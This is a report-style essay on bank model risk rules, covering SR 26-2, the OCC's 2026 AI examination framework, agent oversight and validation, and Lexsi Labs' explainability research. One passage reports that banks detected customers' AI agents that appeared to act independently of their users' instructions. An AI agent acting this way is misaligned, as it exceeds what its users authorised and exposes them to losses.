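The OCC (2026) presented the new guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and concentrate examinations on risk. This could improve safety as well as save money. A hypothetical bank has 300 models and ten validators, who each work 220 days a year. If they spend equal time on every model, each model gets about seven days. If they spend one day on each of 240 minor models, they have almost 33 days for each of the other 60. That is enough time to rebuild a model independently or test it under unusual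 conditions, which a validator could hardly do in a week.

This only works if the bank classifies its models correctly. A model that decides which customers in financial difficulty can delay their payments might look immaterial because it covers a tiny share of the bank's loans, even though its mistakes could cause those customers to lose their homes. Managers may also be tempted to give a model a low rating because a high one means more work.

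A footnote in SR 26-2 also limits the promise of no supervisory criticism. Supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank that never validates its main credit model could therefore still face action, although the examiner would have to show more than a departure from the guidance.

Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, reports that a new rule from the OCC and the FDIC raises the threshold for formal supervisory criticism and gives banks more responsibility for managing downside risk. Weak validation often causes no loss for years, so an examiner who notices it early may have less power to insist on a correction. This seems more serious than the end of annual reviews, which many models don't need.

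Critics also object to the exclusion of generative AI and agents. The agencies excluded these systems because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and left banks to choose controls through their own risk management. They also planned to request information on banks' use of AI. Detailed rules for agents could soon be out of date, so the agencies had some reason for the exclusion. But novelty is also a reason for supervision, and the exclusion left banks with less guidance on these systems than on those they had more experience with.

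American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that every part of a bank's governance, from procurement to internal audit, now has to adapt to machines that act without being asked. It proposes testing whether a bank could immediately name the individual, rather than a committee, accountable for each agent in its critical processes. The test is useful because it is easy to run and a bank can fail it. Passing proves less than failing does, since the named person may not know how often the agent makes mistakes.

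### The OCC's framework for examining AI

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54) introduced the examiners' framework on November 4, 2026. US government documents now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence, so the title does not refer to machines that outperform humans at everything. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved the text.

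The framework is most relevant to generative AI and agents, because SR 26-2 still covers other models. It has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. Two of the components belong to two pillars each:

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the bank allows the system to do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
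| Control | What prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | Cybersecurity, compliance, privacy, data governance, model risk management, human oversight controls |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability, human oversight controls, performance monitoring, reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
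| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation and auditability, third-party and vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge |

Compared with the 2011 guidance, this shifts attention from whether an estimate is correct to what a system can do. A validator checking a credit score mainly needs to know how well it predicts default, while an examiner checking an agent also needs to know which accounts it can reach, who can stop it and how the bank would undo its actions. Explainability still counts as one of several factors in classifying risk. The compliance component also covers the risk that opaque systems can make an outcome harder to explain. A bank's legal duties stay the same, so a lender that uses an agent to refuse loans still has to give applicants the real reasons.

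The framework creates no new requirements. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not need to define a separate risk appetite for AI. For example, if an agent sends money to the wrong account, that is an operational risk, as it would be if an employee did it.

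Banks will probably study the framework anyway. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that it offers insight into what examiners may consider. But nearly all of the framework's suggestions are things a bank "may" or "could" do, so two examiners could reach different conclusions about the same agent, and a bank that disagreed with either would have no firm standard to cite.

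### Human in the loop and human on the loop

Supervisors distinguish a human in the loop, who approves each output or action in advance, from a human on the loop, who monitors a system that acts on its own. Morrison Foerster notes that someone on the loop needs the authority and the practical ability to intervene. An employee who watches a dashboard but has to call another department to stop the agent would not meet that requirement.

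The choice depends on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, the volume of work and whether anyone can reverse the action. Suppose an agent sends 3,000 payments a day. If a person spends two minutes approving each one, the bank needs 100 hours of review a day, or more than 13 full-time employees. The bank could instead require approval only for payments above $10,000. If these make up 3% of the total, the reviews take three hours a day.

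The other 2,910 payments would have a human on the loop. If the agent works for ten hours a day, it sends about five payments a minute. If an employee takes ten minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, about 50 payments will already have gone out. Monitoring can limit the damage from a fault but can't prevent all of it. A bank that uses monitoring should also cap the amount the agent can send in an hour, since an automatic limit works even when nobody is watching.

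People who approve an AI agent's actions in advance can also miss errors. In the clinical trials on automation bias, trained doctors accepted many wrong recommendations, and someone who approves 90 payments in a row may do the same.

### One agent that drafts memos and one that sends payments

The OCC's overarching principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank can classify its systems by those consequences, by the degree of human oversight and by the "transfer of agency", meaning how much of a decision or action the bank has handed from a person to the system. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers.

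Two hypothetical agents show how this works. One uses a large language model to read loan files and draft credit memos for loan officers. The other uses a few fixed rules to pay supplier invoices below $5,000 that match an order.

| | Memo agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Large language model | A few fixed rules |
| Result of an error | A faulty draft | Money goes to the wrong place |
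| Can staff reverse it? | Yes, before anyone uses the memo | Perhaps not |
| What the bank has handed over | Drafting | Starting a payment |
| Human oversight | An officer checks each memo | An employee monitors the payments |
| Likely tier | Lower | Higher |

The OCC gives nearly the same example. It suggests that a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

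The payments agent also exposes a gap in the earlier guidance, SR 11-7, which would not have counted it as a model because it produces no estimate. SR 11-7 might have covered a small statistical model that predicts how many customers will visit a branch, but not this agent, which can send money out of the bank. SR 26-2 excludes the payments agent too, both because it is an agent and because it follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them.

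The memo agent's lower tier depends on how people use it. If loan officers have 40 memos to sign each day and no time to read the files, the agent's draft effectively decides who gets a loan, even though the software and the official procedure are the same. The alleged 1% target at naviHealth would have had a similar effect on an estimate that was officially only advice. An examiner should therefore check how often officers change the drafts and how long they spend on them, as well as the written policy.

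Confidential data could also raise the memo agent's rating. Morrison Foerster lists data sensitivity and the scope of an agent's permissions among the relevant factors. If the bank later lets the agent email its memos to applicants, it should classify the agent again, because a wrong memo could reach an applicant before any employee has seen it.

### How to validate an agent

Staff can check the payments agent in the example by reading its rules, but they can't do this if a language model decides which invoices to pay. The three parts of validation also become harder to apply. The bank may know little about how the vendor built the model, so it can't fully assess conceptual soundness. The vendor may also update the model at any time, which makes earlier tests less informative. Under the OCC's framework, banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to systems that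 change quickly or give different answers to the same input.

Outcomes analysis is still possible, but finding rare errors takes many tests. Suppose the agent makes one wrong payment in every 5,000. A test on 1,000 past invoices would have an 82% chance of finding no errors, and the bank might conclude that the agent was reliable. At 3,000 payments a day, it would then send about three wrong payments in a five-day week. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 5,000, the bank would need about 15,000 tests without an error.

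A bank with this volume of payments could run the agent on five days of past invoices without letting it send money. The bank would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model. Past invoices would contain few attempts to trick the agent, so the bank should add forged ones. The framework's monitoring after launch covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An agent that is right 99.98% of the time has excellent average performance, but the bank's losses depend on the size of the payments it gets wrong.

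### When a customer's agent logs in

Banks also have to deal with agents they did not build or choose, because customers can give an AI assistant their username and password and let it operate their accounts. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an Axios article from October 22, that major US banks had detected such agents, some of which appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Most of the article's sources are unnamed, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. The evidence that customers use agents is therefore stronger than the evidence that the agents act independently.

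Several large banks have responded by blocking or restricting outside agents and rewriting their terms of service. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said that letting in any outside agent would be "just too risky" for the bank and its clients, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). The problem may still be small, since Richard Wurster, head of the brokerage Charles Schwab, gets a daily report of blocked agents and said there were not many.

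Model validation doesn't help much here, because a bank can't inspect or test every assistant its customers might use. It can control only what an agent is allowed to do after logging in. Mills reports that most banks have authorized read-only access or are moving towards it, so that an agent could see a customer's balance but not move money. Banks already give budgeting apps this kind of access.

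Shared passwords make such limits difficult to enforce, since the agent looks like the customer to the bank. A banking source told Dunya News that a transaction cannot be considered unauthorized if the customer shared their login details. A customer whose agent misunderstood an instruction might therefore have to bear the loss. Separate logins for agents would let a bank set a spending limit and record which actions the customer took personally. A complete ban is safer in the short term, but customers who want to use an agent may choose one that is harder to detect.

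The OCC's framework covers outside agents under operational resilience. This makes sense because the bank's main task is to detect and contain a problem it did not cause. The framework does not settle who should pay when a customer's agent makes a mistake.

### Canada and the UK kept AI within model risk rules

Canada has taken a different approach from the US. Its banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, which is due to take effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods and does not require the output to be a quantitative estimate. A bank or insurer will therefore have to manage a language model under the same guideline as a credit-scoring model.

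Each model gets a risk rating, which can reflect its complexity, its autonomy and its effect on customers. The rating determines how much review, approval and monitoring the model needs, from the initial case for building it to its retirement. The guideline also applies to insurers, so it would cover claims models that US bank guidance doesn't.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024. The statement covers banks with permission to calculate their regulatory capital using their own models. Its five principles address identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. The statement's definition of a model allows qualitative output, so it can include a system that writes text.

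SS1/23 also makes a senior manager responsible for the bank's overall model risk management. This partly answers the question in American Banker about who is accountable, although one executive at a large bank can't personally follow every agent.

The main differences are:

| | Institutions covered | Language models included? | What determines the level of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets | No | The model's inherent risk and materiality |
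| OCC framework | National banks and others that the OCC supervises | Yes | Consequences, transfer of agency and human oversight |
| E-23 | Canadian federally regulated banks and insurers | Yes | A risk rating that can include complexity, autonomy and effect on customers |
| SS1/23 | UK banks with approved internal models for capital | Yes, if they meet the definition | Materiality and complexity |

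The Canadian and British approach lets a bank keep one inventory without having to decide which document covers a system that combines a credit score with a language model. In the US, an AI loan agent might use a traditional scoring model covered by SR 26-2 and a language model covered only by the OCC's framework. Separate reviews could miss an error in how the two work together, such as the language model passing the wrong income to the scoring model.

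The American approach suits the payments agent better. Under SS1/23, banks should consider applying its principles to rule-based methods that are complex and materially affect decisions. A few simple rules that send money may not be complex enough to qualify, although their consequences are serious. The OCC's approach would cover them because it focuses on what a system can do.

State regulators examine state-chartered banks together with the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and the OCC does not supervise these banks. State regulators issued their own examination guide in 2026, so examiners may ask two banks with identical agents different questions depending on who chartered them.

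### When supervisors could accept a model they cannot fully explain

Rules on model risk usually require a bank to understand its models, but few specify how well it must be able to explain them. In a 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could accept limited explainability if a complex model performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. These safeguards would include close control of data and continuous monitoring of performance, as well as the stability tests, human oversight and circuit breakers described earlier.

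The paper suggests tighter limits for models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of risk, or set a minimum for the result, known as an output floor. Suppose a standard formula requires $100 million of capital and the floor is 72.5% of that. If the bank's model calculates $60 million, the bank still has to hold $72.5 million. The floor limits the damage if the model's figure is wrong, even if nobody understands why it was so low.

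A floor is a good safeguard because it doesn't depend on a correct explanation. A loan refusal has no obvious equivalent, since the applicant is entitled to reasons and a limit on the bank's losses would not help her. The case for accepting an opaque model is therefore stronger for capital or fraud detection than for deciding who gets credit.

Supervisors should also ask banks to prove that an opaque model performs better than a readable one. In the TabArena comparison, the opaque model's advantage was negligible for consumer credit but substantial for company bankruptcies. A supervisor could require a bank to build a readable model for the same task, report the difference in performance on its own recent data, and repeat the comparison whenever it retrains the opaque model.

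## The research programme and platform of Lexsi Labs

Lexsi Labs, formerly AryaXAI, develops tools that banks and other regulated businesses need to explain, monitor and audit opaque models. It is part of Aurionpro, an Indian company that sells software to financial firms. Lexsi Labs describes its goal as AI systems that are "transparent, reliable, and value-aligned".

Lexsi Labs grew out of Arya.ai, an Aurionpro company that sells AI to banks and insurers. IT Voice's *Aurionpro’s subsidiary AryaXAI Launches AryaXAI AI Alignment Labs in Paris and Mumbai* describes AryaXAI as Arya.ai's research group and dates its launch to December 2024. By November 2025 the group was publishing as Lexsi Labs. It also sells a commercial platform called AryaXAI, which is the kind of tool it studies.

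Aurionpro's product page *Artificial Intelligence* lists Axis Bank and the insurers Tata AIG and ICICI Lombard among Arya.ai's customers. The projects it describes for them involve identity checks and customer onboarding, so they are not evidence that banks rely on the explanation methods.

Vinay Kumar, who co-founded Arya.ai and founded the lab, made the case for the platform in an interview with Ranjan, *AryaXAI Is The Most Critical Value-Add To ML Stack For Enterprises*. He argued that regulators want explanations but there is no standard for them, and that a bank could use a separate explanation method to hide its model's reliance on gender or ethnicity. This danger is real, but it applies to every post-hoc explanation method, including his company's own, Backtrace, which he calls one of the most accurate and "true-to-model".

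### How DLBacktrace passes relevance back

A neural network passes numbers from its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and usually applies a simple function, such as replacing a negative total with zero. *DLBacktrace* (Sankarapu, Chitroda and colleagues, 2024) works backwards through these layers. It gives the output a relevance of 1, divides it among the units that fed the output, and divides it again at each earlier layer until all the relevance has reached the inputs.

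In the default mode, unit j passes this much of its relevance rⱼ to input i:

rᵢⱼ = rⱼ × |wᵢⱼxᵢ| / (Pⱼ + Nⱼ + bⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼxᵢ is the input multiplied by its weight, Pⱼ is the sum of the positive contributions to the unit, Nⱼ is the total size of the negative ones, and bⱼ is the unit's constant term, or bias.

An invented network scores credit risk with two hidden units and no biases. The applicant's scaled inputs are 4 for card use, 2 for missed payments and 3 for income:

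- Unit A = card use + 2 × missed payments = 8
- Unit B = 3 × missed payments − income = 3
- Risk score = A + 4 × B = 20

Unit A supplies 8 of the 20 points, so its relevance is 0.4 and unit B's is 0.6. Unit A received 4 points each from card use and missed payments, so it splits its relevance equally between the two. Unit B received 6 points from missed payments and −3 from income, so it splits its relevance two to one between them.

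| Input | Relevance from A | Relevance from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Missed payments | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Income | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The method gives card use and income equal relevance, but they move the score in opposite directions. Setting card use to zero would lower the score from 20 to 16, while setting income to zero would raise it to 32. A lender would therefore be wrong to list income as a reason for refusal. A refusal letter would need something like the method's contrastive mode, which keeps separate positive and negative relevance for each unit.

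The example uses the absolute value of Nⱼ. The paper defines Nⱼ as a negative number, but under that definition unit B would pass on 1.8 units of relevance after receiving only 0.6. This is probably a mistake in the notation, because the paper attributes any lost relevance to biases and does not mention gains.

DLBacktrace needs no reference group or random sampling, so it gives the same answer every time. This helps an auditor reproduce an explanation, although a repeatable explanation can still be wrong. Without a reference group, the method can't show, as SHAP does, why an applicant scored worse than people who were approved. It works only on neural networks whose weights the user can read, even though its paper calls it "model-agnostic". It therefore can't explain boosted trees or a vendor's closed model.

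### How DLBacktrace performed in its developers' tests

Sankarapu's team tested the method on 1,024 loans from Lending Club, 500 small photographs and a set of film reviews. The table compares it with the best rival on each measure:

| Test | DLBacktrace | Best rival | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans: MPRT | 0.562 | 0.684 (SHAP) | Lower |
| Loans: complexity | 2.201 | 1.234 (SHAP) | Lower |
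| Photographs: faithfulness correlation | 0.199 | 0.018 (SmoothGrad) | Higher |
| Photographs: pixel flipping | 0.199 | 0.249 (Grad-CAM) | Lower |
| Film reviews: word removal | 15.3 | 53.5 (Integrated Gradients) | Higher |

The loan result is the most relevant to banks, but it is hard to interpret. The paper expands MPRT as "Maximal Perturbation Robustness Test" and concludes that DLBacktrace is more robust than SHAP and LIME. In the research literature, MPRT stands for model parameter randomization test, which scrambles the network's weights and checks whether the explanation changes. The paper reports a separate figure for each layer of the network, which is consistent with that test. If the paper did use it, the low figure is still a good result, but it would show that the explanations depend on what the network learned, not that they stay stable when an applicant's data change slightly.

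On photographs, DLBacktrace clearly beat the other methods, but its faithfulness correlation of 0.199 is still weak, since 1 would be perfect. It came fourth of seven on the word-removal test, which compares the effect of removing the most relevant words first with that of removing the least relevant first. It did better than random scores, which got 0.6, so its relevance scores carry some information, but fourth place does not support the paper's conclusion that it performs better across various model types.

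The paper did not compare the method with layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that also passes relevance backwards through a network and would have been the most informative comparison. The tests were also the developers' own. A bank considering the method should repeat the loan test on its own network and add the FinRegLab test, which involves changing the named inputs to see whether the predicted risk falls.

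### A benchmark that needs checking itself

Seth, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *xai_evals*, offer a software package for comparing explanation methods. It generates explanations with SHAP, LIME, DLBacktrace and others, then scores them on measures such as faithfulness and sensitivity to noise. For a table of data with n inputs, the paper defines faithfulness as:

faithfulness = (1/n) × Σ |f(x) − f(xᵢ′)| × |aᵢ|

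Here, f(x) is the model's output, f(xᵢ′) is the output after changing input i, and aᵢ is the share the explanation gives to that input. A method that multiplied all its shares by ten would score ten times higher without explaining anything better, so the formula is unsuitable for comparing methods that use different scales.

The software also seems to calculate faithfulness and complexity differently from how the paper defines them. The faithfulness formula can't produce a negative number, but the paper's worked example gives −0.568. Complexity is defined as the share of inputs with a nonzero attribution, so it can't exceed 1, but the example gives 4.0, which looks like a count of the four inputs.

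That example applies SHAP to a model that classifies iris flowers, and it is the paper's only scored explanation. The paper still concludes that its experiments showed the package to be effective in comparing methods. A standard package would help lenders validate their explanation methods, but a validator who used this one would first have to read its code and test it on a model whose correct explanation is known.

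### What Orion-MSP adds to table-based prediction

Orion-MSP (Bouadi, Seth and colleagues, 2025) is one of the pretrained tabular models introduced earlier, which predict new cases directly from a table of past ones. It extends TabICL, another of these models. It processes inputs individually and at two coarser scales, with about one group for every four inputs and one for every sixteen. It compares each input mainly with its neighbors and a few shared summary tokens, because comparing every input with every other takes a lot of computation in wide tables. A memory module stores patterns from the past cases for use in the predictions.

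Across 244 datasets, Orion-MSP had the best average rank, 3.58, ahead of TabPFN at 4.61 and boosted trees at 6.4 or worse. The practical difference is smaller than these ranks suggest. On finance datasets, Orion-MSP's accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 81.2% for CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, and 82.1% for Orion-BiX, the lab's other model. On medical datasets, Orion-MSP reached 80.5%, compared with 79.5% for the best boosted-tree model.

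On tables with more than 100 inputs, Orion-MSP was 88.6% accurate by the paper's own figures, while all three types of boosted trees were 90.0% to 91.6% accurate. The paper nevertheless states that the model excels on wide tables, where its design should help most. Accuracy on wide tables matters for lenders because the credit file in the FinRegLab study had 652 inputs.

Predictions may also be unstable. The paper states that a prediction must depend only on the past cases and the new case itself, but the final stage it describes lets new cases draw on one another. If the software works as described, an applicant's score could change with the other applications in the same batch, and no explanation based on her own file would reveal why. A bank can check this by scoring the same person alone and then in several different batches.

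Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *TabTune*, present the lab's library for running and fine-tuning seven such models through one interface. It measures calibration and differences between demographic groups as well as accuracy. The paper is candid about the lab's own model. A newer TabPFN overtook it, with an average rank of 4.13 to Orion-MSP's 4.61, and fine-tuning often made Orion-MSP worse:

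| Orion-MSP | Finance accuracy | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tuning on small practice tasks | 82.1% | 77.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.0% | 74.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA | 78.5% | 63.5% |

A hospital that fine-tuned the model on its own data could lose up to 17 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning also roughly doubled the model's calibration error on the largest collection of datasets, from 0.022 to 0.047. The paper reports identical calibration figures for fine-tuning with and without LoRA, even though the accuracy differs, so its calibration results for LoRA are probably wrong.

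The fairness test used data on income, German credit and criminal reoffending. Without fine-tuning, the share of people for whom Orion-MSP predicted the positive outcome differed between groups by an average of 34 percentage points. Another model, Mitra, had a gap of only 2 points, but its accuracy was 69%, compared with 88% for Orion-MSP. A model that gave everyone the same answer would have no gap, so a lender has to consider this measure alongside accuracy.

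*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) appears to be an outside test of Orion-MSP. It tested the model on eight medical datasets, first with all 12 layers and then with some removed. Removing half of the layers lowered the score from 0.756 to 0.753 on MIMIC, a set of intensive care records, and from 0.888 to 0.875 on SUPPORT2, which covers seriously ill patients. Much of the model's depth therefore seems to add little. The test does not repeat the lab's original comparison.

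Competing models have also improved. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its strongest version beat AutoGluon, which combines many models, in 79% of comparisons on TabArena. *OrionMoE-v1.0* (2026) estimates the remaining room for improvement at 18.2% for the first version of TabICL, which Orion-MSP extends, and 7.2% for TabPFN-3.5. A bank choosing a model now should not rely on the rankings from November 2025.

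### Is interpretability a form of alignment?

The lab's *Interpretability as Alignment: Making Internal Understanding a Design Principle* (2025) proposes that developers should plan from the start to be able to inspect a model's internal workings, instead of adding explanations once the model is finished.

Two earlier cases support the idea. Researchers looked inside the pneumonia model and GPT-4o and found causes of dangerous outputs that they could remove or suppress.

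Inspecting a model can reveal what it computes, but aligning it also requires evidence about what it should compute. For example, someone could have understood every calculation in the healthcare model that predicted cost and still believed that it ranked patients by need.

### The parts of a platform and the EU AI Act

The cases suggest that a platform for high-stakes models must be able to identify the model, data and people behind any decision, and to stop the model when something goes wrong.

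Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act set the main technical requirements for high-risk systems, including most credit scoring. They cover risk management (9), data governance (10), technical documentation (11), automatic logs (12), information for the organization using the system (13), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). The Act does not prescribe particular software, so this matching is approximate:

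| Component | Purpose | Main articles |
|---|---|---|
| Model inventory | Lists each model's owner, approved uses and risks | 9, 11 |
| Data lineage | Traces each input to its source | 10 |
| Versioned training | Keeps each version with its data, settings and test results | 10, 11, 15 |
| Stored explanations | Keeps the reasons and the method that produced them | 12, 13 |
| Drift monitoring | Detects changes in applicants, data or accuracy | 9, 15 |
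| Policy rules | Sets limits that apply whatever the score | 9, 14 |
| Approval and override | Lets authorized staff change a decision | 14 |
| Audit log | Records events so that nobody can quietly alter them | 12 |
| Suspension | Stops the model and switches to another process | 14, 15 |

These duties fall mainly on a system's provider. A bank that builds its own credit model is the provider, while a bank that buys one depends on the vendor for much of the evidence. Applicants' rights to an explanation come from Article 86 and the GDPR, not from Article 13.

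AryaXAI advertises many of these components, including explanations, drift alerts and versioned policies. Its audit records cover who selected the training data and why, how a rival model performed and who approved the final version. According to Kumar's interview with Ranjan, the platform offers about seven drift measures, including the population stability index, and lets users trace any prediction to the state of the model that made it. AryaXAI's description does not include a control for suspending a model. Even a platform with every component would not satisfy Article 14 by itself, because a bank also needs staff with the time and authority to override a decision.

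### One refused loan from application to audit

Suppose the hypothetical lender with the three-input formula receives an application for a €12,000 loan in March 2028. The inventory shows that version 12 of the lender's model is allowed to score loans of up to €20,000. The platform records that the data on the applicant's card use and two missed payments came from a credit bureau's file that morning, and that her address came from the application form.

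The model estimates a 38% risk of missed payments, above the 25% limit. A policy rule sends every refusal over €10,000 to a loan officer, who sees the score and the reasons, confirms the refusal and records why. The platform stores the inputs, the score, the reasons, the reference group and the version of the explanation software. The applicant receives a letter that lists missed payments as the main reason.

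A week later, the drift monitor shows that the share of applicants with missed payments has doubled. The bank suspends the model, and loan officers assess new applications by hand. They find that the bureau has been counting some missed payments twice.

An auditor then reloads version 12 and corrects the applicant's file from two missed payments to one. Her estimated risk falls to 23%, so the bank should have approved her. The bank uses data lineage to find everyone else whose application used a faulty file, and reviews any refusals among them without waiting for complaints.

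The explanation in the letter was faithful because the model did respond to two missed payments, but the input from the bureau was wrong. The auditor could not have found the bureau's mistake if the bank had stored only the explanation. If the bank had kept only its newest model, the auditor might have tested a version that never scored her. With a model like Orion-MSP, the bank would also have to keep the exact table of past loans it supplied, because changing those cases can change the prediction.

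Kumar notes that financial decisions can remain open to scrutiny for decades, but the GDPR does not let a company keep personal data longer than necessary. A bank therefore has to set a retention period for each kind of record and be able to justify it.

### Explaining 4.2 million payments a day

The costs grow when a platform has to work quickly. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, describe the payment fraud system mentioned earlier, which scores 4.2 million card transactions a day, an average of 49 a second. About 0.08% are fraudulent. The model catches 83% of the frauds, and 71% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. These rates imply the following daily totals:

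| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,789 | 1,139 | 3,928 |
| Not flagged | 571 | 4,195,501 | 4,196,072 |
| Total | 3,360 | 4,196,640 | 4,200,000 |

The system would stop up to 1,139 legitimate payments a day, or about 416,000 a year. Some of these would go to an analyst instead of being blocked automatically, but the paper does not give the split. Plain accuracy is a useless measure here, since a system that never flagged anything would be right 99.92% of the time.

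In its limitations section, the paper describes the case as a "representative system profile", not a specific deployment, although it refers elsewhere to a system deployed at a European retail bank. The totals therefore come from a realistic exercise, not from a bank or a simulation.

The 200-millisecond limit covers scoring as well as explanation. The paper gives these typical times for each kind of explanation, which it did not measure on the system:

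| Explanation | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for decision trees | Under 50 ms | Every payment |
| Similar past payments | About 60 ms | No main role |
| LIME | About 80 ms | No main role |
| Counterfactual | About 100 ms | Disputes and analyst reviews |
| Rules that approximate the whole model | Too slow | Weekly report |

SHAP leaves the most time to spare within the limit. A counterfactual alone also fits, but running it after SHAP would leave only about 50 milliseconds for everything else. At 50 milliseconds each, SHAP explanations for every payment would take 58 hours of computing a day. The bank would need two or three processors running constantly, and more at busy times. Explaining only the flagged payments would take just over three minutes a day.

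The bank may not need to explain any payment within the limit. It could store the inputs and the model version, block the payment and calculate the SHAP values a few seconds later, when an analyst opens the case. For decision trees, SHAP can calculate the values exactly, so the result would be the same if the bank also kept the reference data and settings. The exception would be a system that uses the explanation to decide whether to block the payment.

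Mestre and colleagues chose these uses by rating each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties and combining the ratings. The approximate rules scored 3.90, SHAP 3.82 and counterfactuals 3.80. Raising SHAP's rating for auditability by one point would put it first, so the ranking reflects the authors' judgment more than a measured difference. Their case for giving different people different explanations does not depend on the exact scores.

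In their sample counterfactual, the bank tells a cardholder that it would have accepted the payment if it had been below £120 and made in the country where the card is registered. This explanation would help a genuine customer, but would help a thief with a stolen card even more, so the bank should confirm the customer's identity before giving it.

### Governing a language model

A platform for credit models can reconstruct most decisions from the inputs and the model version. A language model's answer can also depend on retrieved documents, notes saved from earlier conversations and results from other software. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent researcher's design for a governance layer, proposes controls for each of these.

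Sure gives the example of a customer support agent that retrieves an outdated policy, uses a note written by another team and then calls a tool with wider permissions than those of the employee it is helping. The language model may have followed its instructions perfectly. Testing the model alone would not reveal the problem, because the fault is in the information and tools the surrounding system gave it.

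The design has seven parts:

- checking whether the user or agent may see a document
- applying company policy before an output or action
- recording the sources behind each answer
- correcting and deleting stored memories
- finding outdated or conflicting documents
- limiting what agents can do
- monitoring the whole system

For each document search, the log should contain at least the query, the identity of the user or agent, the documents and their versions, and the reason for allowing or denying access. This approach emphasises permissions more, and explaining a score less, than AryaXAI's platform does. A lender whose agent reads documents and then calls a credit model would need both access records and score explanations.

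Sure presents AGL-1 as a reference model that companies could assemble from existing products, so its value in practice remains to be shown. Penda Health's AI Consult, described earlier, is a much narrower system that is already in use:

| | AGL-1 | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed design | In use at clinics in Kenya |
| Scope | Language models and agents across a company | Advice on clinicians' notes |
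| Human control | Approval before specified actions | Clinicians must open red alerts but can reject the advice |
| Main records | Permissions, sources, memory and actions | Notes, alerts and clinicians' responses |

Penda's records were useful because managers used them to coach clinicians who left red alerts unresolved. AGL-1 would make it easier to find which document or permission caused a bad answer, but someone would still have to read the logs and fix the cause.

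A complete log shows what information a language model received and what it did, which is enough to catch an outdated policy or a forbidden action, but it does not show why the model wrote a particular sentence. An auditor cannot always reproduce the answer, because the model may respond differently the next time or the vendor may have withdrawn that version, so the platform has to save the original.
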